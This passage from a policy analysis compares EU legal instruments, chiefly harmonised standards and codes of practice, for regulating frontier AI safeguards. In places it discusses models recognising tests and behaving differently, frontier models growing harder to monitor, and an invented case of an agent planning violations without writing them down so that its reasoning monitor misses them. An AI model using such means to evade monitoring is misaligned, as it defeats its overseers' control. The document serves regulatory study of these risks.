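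A developer can also train its model on the tasks in a published test. The standard could instead describe how to construct the tasks and leave the AI Office to keep the actual ones secret. Different laboratories would then use different tasks, and somebody would have to show that these were equally hard. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

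The checklist requires tests to be both reproducible and appropriate. A strict protocol could probably make tests reproducible today, but there is much less evidence that they would measure the danger that matters. For now, a drafter could safely specify how to run and report an evaluation, but not a pass mark.

### Assessing and mitigating risk

Parts of the duty to mitigate are easy to test. The commentary on Anthropic's report mentions a gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. A clause in the standard could require the provider to send a set of forbidden requests every day through each route by which customers reach the model, and to record whether the classifier blocks them. Two assessors reading that record would agree on whether the classifier was working.

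They would agree less about how strong it was. One possible measure is how many hours skilled testers need to find a general way round the safeguards. That number depends on who the testers are, how much they are paid and what they already know about similar models, and a standard cannot easily fix any of these.

The conditions a safeguard depends on can change quickly, as they have for monitoring. Developers often use one language model to review another's actions and the reasoning text it produces while planning them, and to block an action before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques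 are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

A standard might require a monitor to catch 95 of 100 planted violations. A provider could pass with its current model and fail with the next one using the same monitor, so the result would be valid only for the model and monitor tested together. A clause that relied on readable reasoning text would be riskier, because it could continue to give a presumption of conformity after the text no longer reliably showed what the model was doing.

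The clause on whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model is the most important and the hardest to write. The following version is also an illustration.

A harmonised standard could, for example, prohibit a provider from making a model available unless it has shown that the remaining risk of loss of control is acceptably low. The evidence would have to include tests of the model's capabilities and behaviour, and an evaluation of the systems that monitor it. An assessor independent of the provider would have to confirm that the evidence is sufficient.

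This clause would almost certainly fail the checklist, because "acceptably low" and "sufficient" leave room for arbitrary choices. A drafter could replace "acceptably low" with a number, such as a chance of less than one in 100,000 per year. That would be clear, but no test could show that a provider had met it. A laboratory can pull on the eyes of a thousand toys and count how many come off, but nobody can release a model 100,000 times to see how often it escapes human control.

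### What happened when outsiders reviewed such evidence

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 is close to the kind of file that the sample clause would require. Its section on misalignment, the danger of a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, bases its argument on eight main claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Another relies partly on the claim that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". These judgements are careful, but a second laboratory could not repeat them as it could a measurement.

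METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of two such reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), broadly agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

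For the August report, the company and the reviewer agreed about the level of risk but disagreed about the evidence for it and about whether the models had crossed a threshold. Under the sample clause, an assessor in METR's position might accept that the risk was low and still refuse to confirm that the evidence was sufficient, while another assessor could approve the same file.

These reviews are an imperfect test of the clause. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, and METR was not applying criteria that both sides had agreed in advance. A standard that precisely defined the warning threshold might have prevented that disagreement.

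A harmonised standard would have helped less with the evidence itself. METR had extensive access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how far AI is speeding up research at the company. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The AI Office could demand such material, but other experts could not check the result.

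Comparisons between companies are even newer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR called the exercise a pilot.

Bisconti and Galisai would handle this kind of evidence with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to tests and data and states the remaining risk. They note that assessors need a template and a common vocabulary before they can challenge the argument's logic. A standard could supply both. Two assessors would then agree on whether the file contained every part of the argument, though they might still disagree on whether it was convincing.

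### The case for a process standard now

Most of the clauses that work are about procedures, and a standard made up of such clauses looks attainable now. The Commission showed that it accepts this kind of harmonised standard when it cited EN 18286, which consists largely of procedures and records. A frontier standard could build on the Code and the Commission's study of how to allocate responsibility for risk under it, as EN 18286 built on ISO 9001. The study draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries, and its checklist is already halfway to a set of clauses.

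A process standard would make providers' files easier to compare, which matters for an AI Office with few safety staff. It could also make some decisions visible, for example by requiring a provider to fix its limit before it sees the test results and to record every later change with a reason. Routine checks also catch ordinary failures. A daily test of the classifier might have reduced Anthropic's eleven-month gap to a day.

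The objection is that a firm could follow every step the standard requires and still release a dangerous model. The Dutch developer could set its limit at 20 of the 40 networks, write down its reasons, have an outsider confirm that the tests ran correctly, and release a model that breaks into 18.

The presumption of conformity makes this worse. Under the Code, the developer has to defend its limit. If Annex ZA claimed that the standard covered the whole duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, the AI Office would instead have to show that the limit was inadequate. A weak process standard could therefore protect the public less than no standard would.

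This is a good reason to keep the annex narrow. It could cover testing, documentation and reporting, and state that the standard gives no presumption about whether the safeguards are sufficient. The draft of EN 18286 similarly left Article 17(2), on rigour and the level of protection, out of its table. The Commission would have grounds to insist on a narrow annex. It told the Ombudsman that it would check whether AI standards offer "a guaranteed level of protection", and a list of steps cannot guarantee that a risk is low.

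The standard could also include rules that restrict a firm when nobody knows the right threshold. Bisconti and Galisai suggest staged release, in which a provider gives access to more users step by step and watches for early signs of harm. A clause could limit access to 50 vetted customers for the first 60 days and forbid expansion while any serious incident remains unexplained. An assessor can easily check compliance, and the limits would apply whatever the firm writes in its risk assessment. They would not stop a harm that appears only at large scale, or one that a single customer could cause on the first day.

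A narrow process standard with rules like these would be worth having. It would require a provider's safety work to be honest and complete, but the AI Office would still have to judge the result.

### Requirements on products and on firms

The checklist prefers requirements on products, but Article 55 places its duties on providers, as Article 17 does. The Commission could therefore accept clauses about procedures for the same reason that it accepted EN 18286.

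The rule against prescribing a firm's competence or resources would still affect how the standard is drafted. Turning the Code's staffing rule into "at least ten qualified evaluators" would favour large companies and show little about the model. The drafter could instead require the provider to repeat its tests within ten days of any change to the safeguards. A company with too few evaluators would miss the deadline, and an assessor could see that from the records.

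The independence requirement can be rewritten in the same way. Bisconti and Galisai want adversarial testing to be done by teams that are organisationally separate from development. A clause prescribing the company's structure might draw an objection, but a clause barring anyone who trained the model from running the test would be a condition of the test.

Some culture and leadership requirements cannot be converted like this. The Code also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, which is better left in a code of practice because no assessor could measure it in a way that others could reliably reproduce.

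A product requirement also needs a definition of the product, which is not obvious for a general-purpose model. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a firm builds an agent on another company's model, the law treats the model and the system as separate objects, often with different providers. Many safeguards, such as classifiers, customer identity checks and monitoring, are part of neither the weights nor the finished agent and usually run on the model provider's servers. The same weights might be reasonably safe behind those safeguards but dangerous if the provider published them for anyone to download.

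The standard would therefore have to require that the model be tested together with the safeguards the provider supplies with it, and tested again when either changes. It could not cover everything that customers later connect to the model. If the Danish recruitment firm let its software send emails to applicants, any new risk would fall mainly under the rules for high-risk systems.

### Drafts a request could build on

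The request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems, so none of the committee's drafts is written for Article 55. Several other bodies have relevant texts, but most cover only one part of what a frontier standard would need.

| Existing text | What drafters could reuse | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (CEN and CENELEC) | Control of documents and changes, incident reporting | Written for providers of high-risk systems |
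| prEN 18228 (JTC 21) | Risk identification that considers how autonomously a system acts | Unfinished, and concerned with Article 9 |
| prEN 18282 (JTC 21) | Defences against attacks specific to AI | Unfinished, and concerned with Article 15 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Content of logs | Concerns systems, not the testing of frontier models |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Baseline security for AI models and systems | Only a baseline |
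| NIST AI 800-1 (draft, US standards institute) | Practices for managing the misuse of powerful models | Guidance, not clauses with pass or fail tests |
| The Code's Safety and Security chapter | Steps for the whole risk process, incident deadlines | Leaves the risk tiers to each provider |

ISO and IEC also have a project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It could help with the vocabulary and conduct of adversarial tests, where the evaluation clause most needs agreed terms.

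The JTC 21 drafts are difficult for outsiders to use. In January 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the quality management standard had been through public enquiry, and the text of the other main drafts was confidential. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. ETSI, which is writing 17 product standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, works more openly and has put mature drafts online. These don't deal with frontier models, but they show how to write a security requirement that a laboratory can test.

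The most relevant new work for the evaluation and monitoring clauses may come from the UK. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out plans to work with industry on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, and such practices would still need considerable work to become testable clauses. Although the UK has left the EU, its standards body, BSI, is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts could bring the results directly into a European committee.

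## Choosing the legal instrument for frontier safeguards

The EU could put a safeguard for frontier models into a harmonised standard, common specifications, a code of practice or the AI Act itself. Suppose it wanted developers of AI agents to run a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning text and blocks dangerous actions. The wording could be the same in all four, but the choice of instrument would affect how quickly anyone could correct the wording and how far a developer could rely on it.

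### Four instruments compared

| | Harmonised standard | Common specifications | Code of practice | Fixed rule in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts from national standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission, with a vote by member states | Independent experts, with the AI Office's support | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Time to adopt | About six years on average | Unclear, but only after a request for a standard | About ten months for the current Code | Under eight months for the Digital Omnibus, about three years for the AI Act |
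| Time to revise | Months for a small amendment, years for a new edition | Probably months | Probably months | As long as a new law, unless the Commission may amend the rule itself |
| Protection for a firm that follows it | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity | No presumption, but the Commission considers the Code adequate | The firm complies with that rule, though not necessarily with its other duties |
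| May a firm depart from it? | Yes, if it proves compliance in another way | Yes, if its own solution is at least equivalent | Yes, if it proves compliance in another way | No |
| If it is wrong | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation | The Commission can amend or repeal it | The AI Office can ask a signatory for more straight away | It binds every firm until somebody changes it |

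The Commission cannot yet adopt common specifications for frontier models, because it must first request a standard for the duty concerned. Article 56 of the Act as adopted in 2024 provides a separate fallback, which lets the Commission set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

A code is the quickest of the four instruments to write from scratch, but the current Code was still late. It was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared ten weeks later, three weeks before the duties began to apply, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The Commission can also clarify a code without reopening it, as it did in October 2026 when it published a report on how companies should allocate responsibility for risk.

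A fixed rule can still be flexible, because Parliament and the Council can let the Commission amend technical details by itself. The European Commission (2025) gives two examples from the AI Act: the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Legislators can also require a result and leave the method open. The Digital Omnibus bans the sale of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because the provider has not taken adequate measures. Under recital 12, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

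A similar ban could cover agents that foreseeably break into other people's computers. It would not go out of date when monitoring methods changed, but a developer still would not know whether its monitor was good enough, which a standard is meant to establish.

### The case for harmonised standards

The main argument for standards is legal certainty. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without them, each provider has to devise its own way to prove that its approach is adequate, and each assessor has to examine evidence that is hard to compare with other providers' evidence.

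However, certainty matters less to a frontier developer than to the 60-person recruitment firm. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty because they are few, have millions of customers and have market values in the billions. A smaller developer whose model crosses the threshold for systemic risk would benefit more from certainty.

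A harmonised standard also lets developers use better methods. If the hypothetical Dutch developer invents a monitor that works without reading the reasoning text, it can use that monitor and argue directly that it satisfies Article 55. Common specifications would allow this only if the new monitor was at least equivalent to the specified one, and a fixed rule might force the developer to run the prescribed monitor as well.

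The companies' knowledge is another advantage, and it may be easier to use because there are so few of them. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technical standards that leading firms adopt are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a way to develop such a benchmark. Companies would first agree, through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on the "precursory" capabilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Standards bodies, including JTC 21 in Europe, would then turn these into a common measure. Each company would rewrite its safety policy around that measure, so that any two companies claiming to have stayed below a danger level would at least mean the same level.

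A standard gives the whole market one rule. In its request for the AI Act standards, the European Commission said that the standards would help high-risk systems move freely within the EU and let companies, especially smaller ones, compete on equal terms. This argument is weaker for frontier models because the Commission supervises their providers directly, so there is little risk of 27 national interpretations. The larger gain would be international, since a developer might be able to run one set of tests for several countries if a European standard adopted an international text.

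Waiting also carries a risk. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that if formal standards arrive too late, the practices of large companies become the standard by default and are hard to replace once everybody has built around them.

### Slow revision

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a system of AI insurance, calls speed the main challenge for AI standards and says that capabilities are shifting significantly every few months. Methods for testing models and fixing their weaknesses have to change at the same pace. A standard that took six years to develop would describe safeguards for models no longer on sale. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, also notes that technical advances could make standards for AI models less relevant.

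Drafters can reduce the problem by keeping the parts that change fastest out of the clauses. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard require providers to refresh their collection of simulated attacks periodically, and to re-evaluate a system after significant changes, under a decision rule they wrote down in advance. Providers can then update the tests for years without any change to the clause.

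Someone still has to decide which tests go into the collection. If the standard refers to a dated version, it is clear which tests count, but they start to go out of date immediately. Referring to the latest version keeps the tests current, but means the Commission gives legal effect to material it has not reviewed. For a safeguard that affects public safety, a dated reference is better, as long as it does not stay in force for too long.

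The Commission could give the citation an end date, as it often does for an old edition of a standard when it cites a new one. The presumption for a frontier standard could then lapse after, say, 18 months unless the Commission renewed the citation. Regulation 1025/2012 does not expressly provide for temporary citations, so legislators might want to add this power to the new standardisation regulation.

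Other proposals would speed up the drafting. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* suggests developing AI standards through open, repeated trials and having standards bodies ratify the results. It cites TCP/IP, the protocols that run the internet, which developers improved this way while the more formal OSI project fell behind. The researcher Kristina Fort would let AI safety institutes write standards. She argues that their expertise would make them faster than the joint ISO and IEC committee, although people might see them as less legitimate, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

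In the EU, a European standards body would still have to adopt a text from either route, and the Commission would have to cite it. But drafting, enquiry and voting take about half of the six years, so starting with a tested text could save a lot of time.

### A few developers with most of the expertise

Schuett and colleagues make a detailed case against writing specific requirements too early. They distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules are easier to enforce and give more certainty, but principles work better when the regulator does not yet know which behaviour would reduce the risk.

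For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific as good practices emerge. Their warning against too much detail also covers voluntary standards, so moving a premature rule from the law into a standard would not resolve their concern.

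To find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its full abilities with suitable prompts, tools and extra training. The best technique can differ considerably between models, and the developer's own staff usually know it better than anyone else. If a committee prescribed a single technique, the results might be accurate for one company's model but badly underestimate another's.

Schuett and colleagues vary how specific requirements should be by type of safeguard. They think regulators can already be quite specific about what developers must report. Security requirements fall in the middle, because national security experts have knowledge that regulators and standards bodies can use. They would keep requirements for evaluations and capability thresholds abstract for now. Drafters could turn the Article 55 duties into testable clauses in roughly the same order, although Schuett and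 colleagues based their view on who has the expertise, not on the Commission's checklist.

The history of nuclear power in the US supports part of Schuett and colleagues' argument. The regulator began with detailed rules, which many considered too burdensome and which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s it moved towards principles. The comparison is limited, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, because the US military had developed the technology, so nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, which makes early detailed rules even riskier.

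It also makes principles harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues plausibly assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, but a regulator can judge only what it can see. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing against criteria that providers partly define. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing what providers should choose.

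Access to developers would also help regulators. Schuett and colleagues suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

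If the same few companies dominated the committee, they could also write a standard that matched what they already do. *Position* (2026), which favours ISO-like standards, acknowledges the fear that standards create barriers for new companies and strengthen established ones. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could specify more themselves, or reserve the power to decide whether following a standard gives a presumption of conformity. In the EU, the Commission already has this power because it decides whether to cite a standard. But it can use the power well only if its staff can recognise a weak clause, and that expertise is still scarce for frontier models. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has recently appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

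### Protection for a safeguard that no longer works

The presumption of conformity could protect a company after its safeguards have become inadequate. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead firms to comply only superficially or exploit loopholes. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that the AI Act locks in process requirements that may not fit the real risks. A requirement that works for credit scoring may not suit content moderation on a platform. Similarly, a monitor that catches a coding agent breaking into a network might not catch a chatbot manipulating its users.

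Splitting the standard into parts would address this better than making one text more general. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods and evidence, with narrower ones that set thresholds for particular uses. For frontier models, one standard could cover how to run and record tests, and separate ones could cover cyber offence and biological weapons. The Commission could then withdraw the citation of the cyber standard without affecting the others.

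A narrow Annex ZA would limit the protection further, because a developer could not use the presumption to defend the strength of its monitor. The Commission could also restrict the citation, as it did for EN 18031, to conditions under which the safeguard works.

### When a cited safeguard fails

Suppose all four instruments contained the same clause, which required a monitor to catch at least 95 of 100 planted violations from a published set, and the standard's Annex ZA claimed full coverage of the duty to mitigate risk. The Dutch developer releases a new agent, and its monitor catches 97. Three months later, outside researchers write 100 new violations that the agent can plan without putting the dangerous step into words. The monitor catches only 40 of these, so the safeguard does not work even though the developer has followed the clause.

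The case is invented, but it reflects a real concern. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The presumption of conformity would not prevent an urgent response. Under any of the four instruments, the developer could limit access to the agent or add another safeguard the same day. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It could then demand documents and evaluate the agent's model. If that evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 would let the Commission request new safeguards without first proving a breach.

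The response might still be slow. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, and in early December the Commission was still assessing the company's replies. The choice of instrument would affect the developer's legal position and how soon the faulty clause was removed, but not how long officials need to establish the facts.

| Instrument | The developer's position | How the clause changes | How soon |
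|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Keeps the presumption until the Commission rebuts it or removes the citation | A formal objection leads to a restriction or withdrawal, and the committee amends the text | No deadline for the restriction, about seven months for a quick amendment |
| Common specifications | Keeps the presumption until the Commission rebuts it or amends the text | The Commission amends the text after a vote by member states | Probably a few months |
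| Code of practice | Has no presumption and must defend its monitor | The AI Office tells signatories that the measure is no longer enough, and experts revise the Code later | Immediately for the warning, probably months for the revision |
| Fixed rule | Must keep the old monitor running, even if it has a better one | Parliament and the Council amend the law, or the Commission does if they have given it the power | About eight months for a fast law, more than three for an amendment by the Commission |

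The seven-month estimate for the standard is optimistic. It assumes that the committee writes the amendment in one month, that the national bodies approve it in a twelve-week enquiry without a second vote, and that the Commission cites it as quickly as it cited EN 18286. If citation took as long as the 2026 average, the process would take about a year. If the standardisation request had expired, the Commission would have to issue a new one first.

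The presumption would probably matter less for the Dutch developer than this suggests. The researchers' results give the AI Office the evidence it needs to rebut the presumption. The developer would have a good defence against a fine for the first three months, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence and the developer had followed a cited standard. That defence would weaken once the developer knew the results, since its duty to mitigate systemic risks continues after release.

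The other developers that rely on the clause are harder to deal with, because rebutting the presumption for one company's agent leaves it in place for the rest. The AI Office would have to test each agent or wait for the restriction. Under the Code, it could write to all signatories on the same day and ask how well their monitors detect violations that an agent plans without putting the plan into words. No signatory could reply that the Commission must first prove the monitor inadequate. This is the strongest reason to keep such a safeguard in a code for now.

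The drafters could have limited the damage with a clause stating that the published test is valid only for agents that cannot carry out the violations without writing down their plans. The presumption would then never have applied to the new agent, and nobody would have needed to file an objection. But to write that clause, the drafters would have had to foresee how the monitor might fail. They could probably have done so here, because evaluators have already warned about this failure, but the next failure may be one nobody has described.

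### Matching the instrument to the safeguard

The choice therefore depends mainly on how quickly a safeguard is likely to go out of date. Monitors, capability tests and limits on acceptable risk belong in the Code until there is evidence that a method keeps working from one generation of models to the next. Incident registers, log formats and rules on who may copy a model's weights change more slowly, and a narrow harmonised standard could cover them. A fixed rule suits a result that the EU never wants to accept, provided the rule does not prescribe how to prevent it. Common specifications make sense mainly as a backup if the standards bodies fail to produce a standard.

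This division broadly follows the advice of Schuett and colleagues to begin with principles and add rules later. It also supports the Commission's plan to test the Code first, but only for safeguards that are still changing. Waiting has little benefit for the others, and the lead time for a standard is long. If the Commission began work on a request in January 2027 and every step took the average time, it would cite the standard in early 2033.
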